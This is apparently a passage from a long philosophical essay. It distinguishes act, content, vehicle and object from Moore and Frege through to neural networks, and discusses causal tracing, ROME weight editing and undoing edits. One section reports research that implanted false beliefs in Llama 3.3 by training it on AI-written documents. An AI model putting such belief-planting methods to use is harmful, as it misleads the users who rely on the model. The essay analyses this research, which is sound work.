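Another response to the example of pain is that pain has no object, because being in pain is just feeling a certain way. In the 1940s the American philosopher C. J. Ducasse said something similar about colours. On his *adverbial* theory, someone who has a sensation of blue "senses bluely". "She has a limp" describes how a woman walks, rather than relating her to a thing called a limp. "She has a sensation of blue" would similarly describe how she senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore*, this theory was the first reasonably robust answer to the comparison with the bead.

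*Moore on awareness, transparency, and Erlebnis* (Martinis, 2025) describes a related comparison that Moore's contemporary G. F. Stout had used. Stout said that being aware of a sensation differs from being aware of its object in the way that jumping a jump differs from jumping a ditch. The ditch is there whether or not anyone jumps it, but there is no jump apart from the jumping. For Ducasse, the blue in a sensation is like the jump. If he is right, Moore's second step fails, because sensations of blue and green could differ in manner without having different objects. The sensation also would not have to be blue in the way a bead is blue.

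Moore objected that it was unclear how adverbs could describe the structure of what we see. Suppose one person sees a red square to the left of a blue circle, and another sees a blue square to the left of a red circle. Both sense redly, bluely, squarely and circularly, so a list of adverbs leaves out the difference between their experiences. An adverbialist can invent a compound, such as "red-squarely", but then has to explain why everyone who senses red-squarely also senses redly. This is easy to explain if there is an object that is both red and square.

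Even if the adverbial theory is correct, it gives Berkeley's argument little support. His argument depends on objects of perception that turn out to be mental, whereas Ducasse says that a sensation has no object of its own. Sensing bluely is a state of the perceiver, and no doubt a mental one. But a person who knows that the cornflowers in the garden are blue knows something about the cornflowers, and nobody has shown that cornflowers are ways of sensing.

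### Distinct but inseparable

The idealists Moore was addressing agreed that blue and the sensation of blue are distinct, but said that the two form an "organic unity", so that neither would be what it is apart from the other. On this view, talking about blue on its own is an "illegitimate abstraction".

Moore accepted that we should not say of a part what is true only of the whole. He thought idealists following Hegel had turned this rule into a much stronger one, that whatever we say about the part can be true only of the whole. If that were so, we could always replace the part with the whole, which is possible only if they are the same thing. The idealists were therefore saying both that blue and the sensation of blue are two things and that they are one.

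This does not dispose of a more careful idealist, who says only that neither can exist without the other. Some distinct things really are like that. There is no smile without a face, though a smile is not a face. But what reason is there to think that blue needs a sensation as a smile needs a face? One tempting reason is that being known is part of what makes a known thing the thing that it is. In 1919 Moore identified a fallacy behind the general idea that all of a thing's relations are essential to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning in symbols. Here it is for the relation of being known. Let K*a* mean that someone knows the thing *a*, let → mean "if … then", and let □ mean "it is necessary that":

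1. □(K*a* → (*b* = *a* → K*b*)). Necessarily, if someone knows *a*, then if *b* is the same thing as *a*, someone knows *b*.
2. K*a* → □(*b* = *a* → K*b*). If someone knows *a*, then necessarily, if *b* is the same thing as *a*, someone knows *b*.
3. K*a* → □(*a* = *a* → K*a*). This puts *a* in place of *b*.
4. K*a* → □K*a*. Since *a* is necessarily the same thing as *a*, it follows that if someone knows *a*, then *a* could not have existed without someone knowing it.

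The first line is true, because one thing cannot both have and lack a property. The second does not follow from it, because it moves the box from the whole conditional to its second half. Necessarily, if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it does not follow that a bachelor could not have married. Similarly, nothing that is unknown to everyone can be identical with the tower that tourists know, but that tower could have stood in a Paris without tourists.

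An idealist may have another reason for thinking that colours depend on minds, perhaps one based on what colours are. But it would have to be an argument about colours, and it might not apply to towers.

### Looking for the act

The replies so far rely on a distinction between awareness and what someone is aware of. Moore admitted that the awareness is hard to find. When we try to introspect the sensation of blue, he wrote, all we can see is the blue, and the other element is "as if it were diaphanous". Philosophers now call this the *transparency* of experience. It helped Moore explain why idealists had missed the distinction, but it also gave his critics a reason to doubt it. Moore thought we could pick out the awareness if we looked carefully and knew there was something to look for.

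In a review of *The Refutation of Idealism*, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry (1904) complained that Moore separates consciousness from its objects and calls it a relation, but says hardly anything more about it. Perry still thought that this gap did not damage Moore's main point. He considered the attempt to define existence in terms of consciousness refuted, and believed that subjective idealism could not survive without that definition.

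According to Martinis, Moore suggested in 1910 comparing experiences over time. He saw one colour at one moment and a different colour at another, and was conscious of both in exactly the same sense. Since the colours were different and the consciousness was the same, he concluded that the consciousness could not be either colour. The argument is useful, but Moore infers that awareness is something in addition to the colour instead of observing it directly, and he makes the same assumption about a common element as in his 1903 argument.

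Stout and another critic, George Dawes Hicks, objected to the idea that people observe their own awareness as they observe colours. Seeing a colour seems distinct from the colour, but being conscious of seeing does not seem distinct from the seeing in the same way. According to Martinis, these criticisms probably contributed to Moore's change of mind in 1910, when he began to say that we "live through" our mental acts and are aware only of their objects as objects. By 1916 he had a test for telling acts from objects: an act lasts only as long as someone is living through it, but an object may last longer. If someone watches a firework spark go out, both the seeing and the spark end. If they turn their head away, the seeing ends, but they do not observe the spark ceasing to exist.

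Martinis doubts that introspection can establish this difference. A writer may give up on a difficult passage and think of the right wording hours later, perhaps because the thought had continued unconsciously. Someone who wants to adopt a cat does not seem to lose the desire whenever they think about something else. Feeling that our acts end when we stop living through them is not enough to show that they do.

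By 1921 Russell had stopped believing in the act of knowing, which he called "unnecessary and fictitious" because he could not observe it and saw no theoretical need for it. "I think" suggests that a person performs each thought, but Russell preferred "it thinks in me", like "it rains here". He regarded a person as a collection of thoughts, related to one another and to a body, and not as an extra ingredient in each thought. Without a subject or an act, he saw no way to distinguish seeing a patch of colour from the patch itself, so he concluded that the sensation is the patch.

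Berkeley had said in 1710 that the object and the sensation are the same thing, so Russell had apparently accepted the premise that he and Moore had spent years attacking. But he did not become an idealist. He held that the patch of colour is an actual constituent of the physical world. He had earlier argued that the colour and the seeing must be two things because the colour is physical and the seeing is mental. He now thought that one thing could be both physical and mental. He was following William James, who compared experience to paint. In a shop, paint is something to sell, and in a picture the same paint has a "spiritual function". James thought that the same piece of experience could likewise count as a thought when grouped with some experiences and as a thing when grouped with others.

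Russell's change of mind shows that Berkeley's conclusion does not follow even if Berkeley was right about sensation. If all we know is that the colour is the sensation, we could infer that the colour is mental, but we could equally infer that the sensation is physical.

Russell also limited the identity to sensation, which he no longer regarded as a kind of knowledge. He thought that remembering cannot be the same as the event remembered, because the remembering happens now and the event is over. Likewise, a thought of St Paul's Cathedral is here and now, while the cathedral may be somewhere else. He analysed such thoughts using what the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong had called their content, without an act, but the content is still distinct from the building, as an act would be.

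### Hallucination

A hallucination seems to have no object outside the mind for the act to be related to. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, there is no dagger. If awareness is a relation, and a relation needs something at both ends, it is unclear what Macbeth is aware of. Moore did not deal with such cases in his 1903 paper, or with ordinary illusions in which something that is not blue looks blue. When he reprinted the paper in *Philosophical Studies* (1922), he wrote in the preface that it now seemed to him "very confused" and contained "a good many down-right mistakes".

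His first remedy was that we are always aware of *something*, even if it is not a physical object. In lectures of 1910–11 he held up an envelope and said that what each person in the room actually saw was a patch of whitish colour with a certain shape, which he called a sense-datum. *Moore's Dilemma* (2014) points out that he defined sense-data as whatever someone is given in sensory awareness, which left open whether they were mental. The essay also identifies two risky assumptions in this procedure. One is that every sensory experience has an existing object. The other is that these objects share a nature merely because people are aware of them. We would not expect all the things a toddler has put in its mouth to share a nature, for example.

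Moore considered whether visual sense-data might be parts of the surfaces of physical objects, which would keep perception in direct contact with the world. He concluded that they are not, because the sense-data in a hallucination are not part of any physical surface, and he saw no reason to think they differ in kind from those in normal perception. In 1918 he proposed an alternative theory, in which a thing can *seem* blue to someone without anything being blue. For decades he maintained that philosophers could not tell which of the two theories was right, and he rejected the alternative only in his last paper on perception, written in 1953.

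Hallucinations, such as Macbeth's vision of a dagger, refute the claim that merely having a sensation puts us in touch with something independent of us. They give less support to the claim that the things we *know* are mental, because Macbeth does not know that there is a dagger in front of him when there isn't one. To extend the argument to someone who sees a real dagger, we would need Moore's further premise that both people are immediately aware of the same kind of thing. Some philosophers reject that premise, and those who accept it can still say, as Russell did in 1912, that we know about physical things by inference from sense-data.

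### From "known" to "mental"

These objections limit what Moore and Russell can claim. We may not be directly aware of material things, we may not be able to find awareness by introspection, and some of the things we are aware of, such as pains and perhaps hallucinated colours, may well be mental. But Berkeley needed to infer that a thing is mental from the fact that someone knows it, and that inference is invalid. Someone who knows he has a headache knows about something mental, but the headache is mental because of what headaches are, and it would be mental even if he were too busy to think about it. His friend may also know about the headache without it being in the friend's mind.

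## Content: how an object is represented

Some people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra, so there is no fact that Sydney is the capital. These people still have a definite belief, which differs from the belief that Melbourne is the capital. Moore and Russell's distinction between act and object cannot explain the difference, because both beliefs involve the same act, believing, and both lack the fact that would be their object. We need a third term for what makes a belief the belief it is. Philosophers call this *content*, the way the belief presents things as being.

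### Brentano and the aether

The philosopher Franz Brentano wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has an object. There is always something that we hear or hope for, for example. He called this the "intentional inexistence" of the object. "Inexistence" here means existing *in* something, and Brentano's objects were *immanent*, or inside the mind. According to Michon's *Twardowski on Content and Meaning*, Brentano took the idea from medieval philosophy and later gave it up. By 1911 he thought that only real things could be the objects of mental acts.

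The immanent object makes true denials hard to explain. Brentano held that to judge is to accept or reject an object one has in mind. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through the aether, an invisible substance that filled all of space. No such substance exists, so anyone who rejects the aether judges correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* describes the dilemma over what that person is rejecting. If the aether is an object inside the person's mind, it exists, and the person is wrong to reject it. If it is a physical substance outside the mind, there seems to be nothing to reject.

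### Twardowski's distinction

Brentano's student Kazimierz Twardowski proposed a solution in *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1894). A *presentation* is the mental act of having something before one's mind. Twardowski said that it has an object, which is what it presents, and a content, through which it presents that object. The content is literally in the mind and lasts only as long as the act. The object does not depend on the act and is outside the mind, except when someone reflects on one of their own thoughts and the content of that thought becomes the object of another.

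On this account, someone who denies that the aether exists is rejecting a physical substance. They are not denying the content through which they think of the aether, which does exist in their mind. Brentano's immanent object was this content, which he had mistaken for what the judgement was about.

Twardowski had several arguments for distinguishing the content of a thought from its object. One is that a thought about the aether has a content even though the aether does not exist, so the content and the object cannot be the same thing. This does not show that they differ when the object exists, as Salzburg does. Salzburg stands on the site of the Roman town of Juvavum and is also Mozart's birthplace, and a person can think of it as either. If the content of each thought were simply the city, the two thoughts would have the same content. But their contents differ, since a historian could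 know a great deal about Juvavum without having heard of Mozart. The two contents therefore cannot both be the city, and there is no reason to think that either is.

Contents and objects also have different properties. Twardowski's own example was an impossible object, such as a round square. He argued that something in the thought of a round square has contradictory properties, and that it cannot be the content, because the content exists. Ordinary objects make the point better, since a reader may well doubt that anything has contradictory properties. Reinhardt Grossmann, who translated Twardowski's book into English, remarks in *The Fourth Way* that the idea of an equilateral triangle is not triangular and has no shape at all. Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), similarly says that his idea of a projectile weighing 100 kilograms has no weight. The idea of heaviness may be part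 of his idea, but heaviness is not a property of it, just as Germany is a part of Europe and not a property of it.

A content also leaves out most of its object. Someone can think of a table without thinking of the shape of its legs, although the legs must have some shape. Twardowski concluded that nobody can have a complete presentation of anything, because an object has unlimited parts and a thinker can present only a limited number of them.

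Michon says that, in Twardowski's view, the mind is directed at the content, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it is directed at the object. If Michon is right, thinking is directed at something in the mind, and we again face Locke's problem of how to get from ideas to houses. The encyclopedia's reading fits the solution to the aether puzzle better, since someone who denies the aether must be rejecting the substance, not the content. It also fits the claim in Tienson (2013), *Kasimir Twardowski on the content of presentations*, that a content is never directly presented. We can identify it only indirectly, as the content by which we think of a certain object.

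### Painted landscapes and represented facts

Twardowski thought that people confuse content with object because they call both "presented". He compared this with two meanings of "painted landscape". When an artist paints a valley, the valley is a painted landscape in the sense that it is a landscape someone has painted. The canvas is also a painted landscape, but it is a picture, not a landscape. "Painted" adds information about the landscape when it describes the valley, but changes what "landscape" means when it describes the canvas, as "toy" does in "toy soldier".

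"Represented fact" has the same two meanings. It can mean a fact that someone or something happens to represent, or it can mean only a representation. That makes the following argument tempting:

1. A represented fact is in the system that represents it.
2. A represented fact is a fact.
3. So when a system represents a fact, that fact is in the system.

This argument uses "represented fact" in two senses, as Berkeley's argument did with "ideas". "Painted landscape" is ambiguous in the same way, since a museum can own the painting without owning the land it depicts. The first premise is true if "represented fact" means a representation, and the second is true if it means a fact that the system represents.

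### Objects that do not exist

Twardowski's account commits him to objects that do not exist. He held that every presentation has an object, even the presentation of a round square, because otherwise a person who judges that there are no round squares would have nothing to reject. He defended this with a theory on which a name shows that the speaker is having a presentation, expresses the presentation's content, and designates its object. So "round square" must designate something. But the theory assumes that every name designates something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it will convince only someone who already believes this.

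The golden mountain raises the same problem as Macbeth's dagger, since a relation seems to require that both of the things it relates exist. Grossmann points out that if thinking of something is not a relation to it, we need another account of how a thought can be about anything. He keeps the relation but holds that only the idea of the golden mountain exists. The mountain itself does not exist in any way, not even "in the mind". He calls an immanent object a contradiction in terms, because the object of a mental act is never part of the act.

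Meinong developed a similar theory of non-existent objects, which Russell attacked in his 1905 essay *On Denoting*. Russell objected that a round square would be both round and not round, which breaks the law of contradiction. He argued that the grammar of sentences about such objects is misleading. "The golden mountain is tall" seems to pick out a mountain and describe it, but according to Russell it means that there is exactly one golden mountain and that it is tall, which is false. Similarly, if A*x* means that *x* is a substance that fills space and carries light, then "The aether does not exist" means ¬∃*x* A*x*, or that there is no such substance. A person can believe this even if there is no object, existent or non-existent, for them to reject.

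Russell's method removes the non-existent objects, but we still need content. Chemists once believed in phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to escape from things as they burned. Denying that phlogiston exists is different from denying that the aether exists, although both denials are true. The denials differ in how they describe the supposed substance, which is a difference in content.

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell also tried to explain false beliefs without appealing to content. Othello believes falsely that Desdemona loves Cassio. No such fact exists, but Desdemona, Cassio and the relation of loving all do, and Russell said that the belief relates Othello to each of them separately. The belief that Cassio loves Desdemona would involve the same three items, so Russell had to add that believing puts them in an order. But that order is part of how Othello represents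 the world, so Russell had brought back some of what other philosophers called content.

### Vehicle and content

In *Presentational Content*, §45 of his *Logical Investigations*, Edmund Husserl accepted that content is different from the object, but thought that this distinction "will not remotely suffice". He pointed out that "content" could refer to several things.

For Twardowski, a content is in one person's mind, and it begins and ends with one mental act. If two people believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, there are two contents, though in another sense they believe the same thing. Grossmann tries to allow for this by treating a content as a property of mental acts. Your act of thinking about the moon and mine are separate, but they can share a property, just as two apples can both be red. Many philosophers now deal with the problem by distinguishing the vehicle, a particular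 item in the thinker, from the content, which different vehicles can share.

A sentence shows the difference between vehicle and content. Frege describes a sentence as a series of sounds that has a sense, and says that when we call a sentence true, we are really calling its sense true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" takes about two seconds to say. In print it is a few centimetres long, and a reader can rub it out. These are facts about the vehicle. The content has *truth conditions*, which are how things have to be for it to be true. In this case, Canberra has to be the capital. That condition doesn't share the sentence's duration or length, and rubbing out the sentence doesn't remove it.

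A single content can have different vehicles, as when a sentence is translated into French. The same words can also have different contents. Frege imagines a Dr Lauben who says "I have been wounded". Someone else who says those words expresses a different thought, which may be false even if Dr Lauben's was true. So the words alone do not determine the content, and philosophers disagree about what does.

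In a person, the vehicle is presumably some state of the brain, and in a neural network it may be a pattern of activations. Both have a location. Saying that the *content* is in the brain or the network can only mean that the brain or network contains a vehicle with that content. A story is in a book in the same sense. The book contains paper and ink, not the events in the story, and if someone burns it, the story survives in other copies.

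A content also differs from a worldly fact. The belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia has truth conditions, just as the belief that Canberra is the capital does, but no fact meets them. Having a belief with a certain content therefore does not guarantee that there is a corresponding fact, inside or outside the mind.

### If a fact is a true thought

So far "fact" has meant an arrangement of things in the world. If a fact is instead a true proposition, the content of a true belief is itself a fact. This allows a better argument for saying that known facts are internal:

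1. A fact is a true thought.
2. When someone knows a fact, they have that thought.
3. The thoughts that people have are in their minds.
4. So the facts that people know are in their minds.

This argument starts from Frege's view that a true thought and a fact are the same thing. Unlike the argument about represented facts, it does not confuse a representation with what it represents. In the 1990s, philosophers including Jennifer Hornsby and John McDowell defended *identity theories of truth*, which make a claim similar to Frege's. McDowell said that when someone thinks truly, what they think is what is the case.

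Frege rejected the third premise. As Heck (2012) explains, he used "thought" to mean roughly what other philosophers call a proposition, not a mental episode. He agreed that thinking, which happens in a person at a certain time, belongs to the thinker, but he denied that the thought does. He called sensations, feelings and mental images "ideas", and held that an idea belongs to exactly one person and cannot exist without that person. Nobody else can have my pain, for example. If thoughts were ideas, they would be private in the same way.

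Frege argued that the Pythagorean theorem is not an idea in anyone's mind, because people disagree about the same theorem. If each person's thought were part of that person's consciousness, there would be my theorem and your theorem, and I could call mine true while you called yours false without our contradicting each other. Frege compared this to two people arguing about whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. There could also be no shared science, since each scientist would be studying the contents of his own mind.

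Frege's other reason is that a mathematical truth is true before anyone discovers it. An astronomer can use one to work out events in the sky that happened long before anyone on Earth knew that truth, so it must already have been true when they happened.

In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), Frege describes someone looking at the moon through a telescope. The lens forms an image of the moon inside the telescope, and another forms on the observer's retina. Frege compares the moon to what a word refers to, the retinal image to an idea, and the image in the telescope to a *sense*, his term for the way an expression presents its object. The image in the telescope shows the moon from only one side, but several people can look at it, whereas each has their own retinal image. For Frege, a thought is the sense of a whole sentence, so thoughts too can be partial without being private. The comparison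 is imperfect because the image in the telescope would vanish without the lens, whereas Frege believed that a thought needs nothing to sustain it.

Frege said that we *grasp* a thought, and admitted that the word is a metaphor. In a footnote, he observed that what a hand holds is in a sense the content of the hand, but is much more foreign to it than its own bones and muscles. He added that something in the thinker's consciousness must be aimed at the thought, but that this is not the thought itself. So when someone knows a fact, the fact is internal in the *represented* sense, but it is neither *mental* nor *dependent*.

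Even if thoughts were inside people's heads, the things they are about would not be. Frege told Russell that Mont Blanc is not a component of the thought about its height, and Dejnožka (2022) quotes a similar remark, that a truth-value can no more be part of a thought than the Sun can. On Frege's view, then, the Eiffel Tower is not part of the fact that the tower is in Paris. An identity theorist may hold that facts are arrangements of worldly things, and that people think these arrangements themselves. The tower is then part of what a person thinks, but this places the content in the world and leaves the tower outside the person. This version has trouble with false beliefs, since there is no arrangement in which Sydney is the capital of Australia.

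### Objections to Frege's realm of thoughts

Frege argued that thoughts are neither physical things nor ideas, and concluded that "a third realm must be recognized" (translation quoted in Epoché Magazine's *Why Thoughts Are Not In The Head*, 2019). Many readers find this hard to believe, because it is unclear how anyone could grasp a thought if thoughts are outside space and time. Frege said that a thought has effects when someone grasps it and takes it to be true, which may lead them to act, but this describes only what happens after the grasping. Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, notes that Frege himself called grasping "perhaps the most mysterious of all" processes. Kamangar (2021) objects that the usual reading of Frege explains grasping and judging by appealing to thoughts, but doesn't explain how thoughts relate to a thinker's cognition.

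Frege's argument about Pythagoras's theorem also shows only that a thought does not belong to any one person, not that it could exist without people, as he wanted to prove. The rules of chess belong to nobody, and two players can disagree about them, yet they did not exist before anyone played. Frege would reply that the theorem was true before anyone thought of it. But an opponent can accept that right triangles have always had the property the theorem describes and still deny that a timeless thought about it has always existed.

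Some interpreters doubt that Frege believed in a separate realm of thoughts. Rousse, following Thomas Ricketts and Wolfgang Carl, reads him as pointing out a difference in how we use language. We contradict each other if I assert that there is a tree over there and you deny it, but not if I groan from eating too much and you sigh with contentment. On this reading, thoughts are objective in that different people can assert and deny the same thing, and to grasp a thought is to use the ability to understand language. Rumfitt, in *Objects of Thought*, goes further and argues that ordinary reports of what people think do not relate those people to propositions. If so, "Anna thinks that Canberra is the capital" need not describe a relation between Anna and a thought.

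These objections to the third realm are serious, but they do not save the argument that known facts are in the mind. Saving it requires saying that thoughts are mental while keeping the premise that facts are true thoughts. It would follow that there were no facts before there were minds, so when the first trilobites appeared, it would not yet have been a fact that the Earth had a moon. Someone who thinks thoughts are mental would do better to give up the idea that facts are thoughts.

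## Act, content and object in a neural network

Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model will very probably continue with "Paris". When a person says the same thing, we can distinguish the act of judging, the content of the judgement, the vehicle that carries this content, and the object, which is the fact that makes the judgement true. Most of these distinctions carry over to the model. The object is still the tower's being in Paris, and the content is still that the tower is in Paris. In place of the act there is an event, in which the model computes a pattern of activations and uses it to produce the next word. The vehicle is distinct from this event, as a sentence is distinct from the reading of it, and consists of those activations while the model processes the words and a set of weights the rest of the time.

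Moore thought of the act as awareness, so he might have refused to call this event an act. But even after Russell stopped believing in acts in 1921, he distinguished a thought of St Paul's from the cathedral. To extend the distinction to networks, we only need to show that the vehicle and the fact it represents are different things.

### "Facts stored in the weights"

Machine-learning researchers often write as if the two were the same. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, begin by asking "Where does a large language model store its facts?" They usually use the more careful phrase "factual associations", but the shorter one is common, and it invites this argument:

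1. The facts that a model has learned are in its weights.
2. The Eiffel Tower's being in Paris is a fact that the model has learned.
3. So the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris is in the model's weights.

"Fact" is ambiguous here in the same way Russell found Berkeley's "idea" to be. The first premise is true if "fact" means a stored association, such as a setting of the weights that makes the model continue "Eiffel Tower" with "Paris", and the second is true if it means an arrangement of things in the world. If "fact" means an association in both premises, the second is false, because the tower's being in Paris is not a setting of any model's weights. If it means an arrangement of things in both, the first premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

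Someone who, like Frege, takes facts to be true propositions can accept both premises, but the fact is then in the weights only in the way that a story is in a book.

No engineer expects to find the objects a network represents inside the computer chip. The ambiguity between act, content and object still matters because researchers can now locate "facts" in a network and change them, and it is easy to misdescribe what they have located and changed.

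### Locating an association

Meng and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a *transformer*, like nearly all current language models. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings information from the vectors for earlier words into the current word's vector. A small network called a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, then transforms each word's vector separately.

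Suppose the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and continues with "Seattle". To find out which activations this answer depends on, Meng and colleagues used a method they call *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times:

1. They give the model the sentence and record all of its activations.
2. They give it the same sentence but add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject.
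3. They repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the recorded vectors, at one word and one layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If putting back one vector restores much of the lost probability, that vector carries information that the answer depends on.

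Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the end of the subject's name ("Needle", for instance), recovered up to 8.7 points. At that position, the MLPs contributed much more than attention. Vectors at the end of the sentence also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

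Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that represents a subject and output what the model has learned about that subject. They tested this by trying to change the output of one of these MLPs.

### Changing an association

Their editing method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, *W*, as a memory that pairs *keys* with *values*. A key *k* is a vector of activations that stands for a subject, and multiplying it by *W* gives the value *Wk*, which carries information about that subject. To make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME needs the tower's key, *k*\*, and a new value, *v*\*. It gets the key by averaging the activations for "Eiffel Tower" after various snippets of text. It gets the value by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" without much changing how it completes "The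 Eiffel Tower is a". It then replaces *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text by summing *kk*ᵀ over a large sample of keys, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The column *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the difference between the value we want and the value the memory now gives. The row (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ determines how strongly the change affects each key. Multiplying a column by a row produces a matrix of *rank one*, which gives the method its name. The formula ensures that *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* while changing the values of the sampled keys as little as possible.

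Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Let the first number in a value count towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". Suppose *W* has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each value initially equals its key. We want to change the tower's value from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which means adding (−1, 1).

If we ignore *C* by setting it equal to the identity matrix, the row in the formula is (1, 0), and *Ŵ* has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we instead calculate *C* from a sample that contains the keys for the tower and the Louvre once each, *C* has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1). The row in the formula becomes (1, −2), and *Ŵ* has rows (0, 2) and (1, −1). The results are:

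| Landmark | Key | Value before | Value after, ignoring *C* | Value after, using *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Rome | (0, 1), Rome |
| Louvre | (2, 1) | (2, 1), Paris | (0, 3), Rome | (2, 1), Paris |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Rome | (0, 1), Rome | (2, −1), Paris |

Both edits move the tower to Rome. The edit that ignores *C* also moves the Louvre there, because its key is similar to the tower's. The edit that uses *C* leaves the Louvre in place but moves the Colosseum, which was not in the sample, to Paris. A real memory has far more dimensions to separate keys, but it also stores far more associations.

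Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the model preferred the right answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary further training on the new statement lowered this figure to 40.4%. When they edited the model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it went on to write that Curie was "known for inventing the first vaccine", which was not part of the edit.

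The edits also made the model's writing somewhat less fluent, according to volunteers. The associations run in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Some edits damage the model severely. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to tell GPT-2 XL that China is in Antarctica, and the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. The denominator in ROME's formula and the size of the change to the weights were both about a thousand times outside their normal ranges.

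### What the edits change

If causal tracing shows where a model stores an association, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already got right. The editing method ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. So tracing barely helped predict where an edit would work, even though many of the facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit.

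Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from several others, because each layer adds to the same running vector. They do not dismiss tracing, which shows where the model carries information, but that may not be the best place to intervene. Similarly, a switch in the hallway may control a light in the kitchen.

The location that tracing finds can also vary with the prompt's wording. When Benz and colleagues traced the association between the Eiffel Tower and its location in GPT-2 XL, the result was layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that even the association isn't stored in one place.

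ROME may not erase the old association either. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would undo an edit. They trained such a "mask" on 3,000 edits made with ROME or a related method, then tested it on new edits. Across three models and both methods, zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer made the model prefer its original answer again in 68% to 82% of the new cases. The mask is very unlikely to have supplied those answers, since it worked for many unrelated facts.

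Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit produces an unusually strong signal, which dominates attention in later layers and drowns out the old association. This would explain why edits often fail to affect related answers. However, some of the edits that the mask could not reverse may have erased something. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) similarly reports that after twenty later updates, a model could get the original fact wrong while its probabilities still showed traces of the right answer.

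Other methods seem to change a model more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, treat 24 false claims as true, including that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a newer method related to ROME with further training on 40,000 AI-written documents that presented a claim as true. They then checked whether the model used the cake claim when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false, and had another model argue with it.

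Direct editing did badly on these tests, while models trained on the documents usually applied the false claim and defended it. Absurd claims were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

*ALOE* (2026) notes that current edits to one fact in a model still disturb other facts about the same subject, even though changing someone's birthplace, for example, should not alter what the model says about their employer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that edits that work on the original prompt can also fail when someone asks an ordinary question or makes several edits in a row.

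### How facts and vehicles come apart

These researchers changed vehicles, but they did not change the facts those vehicles had represented about the Eiffel Tower's location, Pierre Curie's career or an oven's temperature. If a fact were the same thing as the weights, changing the weights would have changed the fact. Facts and vehicles also differ in number. That the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark and that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle are arguably one fact, but GPT-2 XL stores two associations for it, and each of the many copies of the model stores its own pair.

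The world can also change while the vehicle stays the same. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, Elizabeth II was the British monarch. She died on 8 September 2022 and Charles III became king, but no weight in any copy of GPT-2 changed as a result. A model's weights can therefore go out of date, which would be impossible if they contained the facts themselves.

Finally, a false representation has a vehicle but no fact. Llama's weights came to carry the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, and there is no such fact for the weights to contain. Vehicles for true claims don't contain facts either. ROME's formula is the same whether *v*\* leads the model to the right city or the wrong one. One could still say that a *true* representation is a relation between the model and a fact, and so has the fact as a constituent. But then the difference between it and a false representation is outside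 the model, and nobody could find it by inspecting the weights.

So the vehicle and the fact are different things, and the fact does not depend on this particular vehicle. That does not show that the model *knows* anything, because the same is true of a telephone directory, which knows nothing. A printer can change an address in the directory without anyone moving house, people can move without the directory changing, and a misprint can give an address where nobody lives. These cases also do not refute Berkeley, who could say that God perceives the tower whatever happens to GPT-2. They show only that representing a fact does not make it internal to the model in the *physical part*, *mental* or *dependent* sense.

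### "Structural idealism" in machine learning

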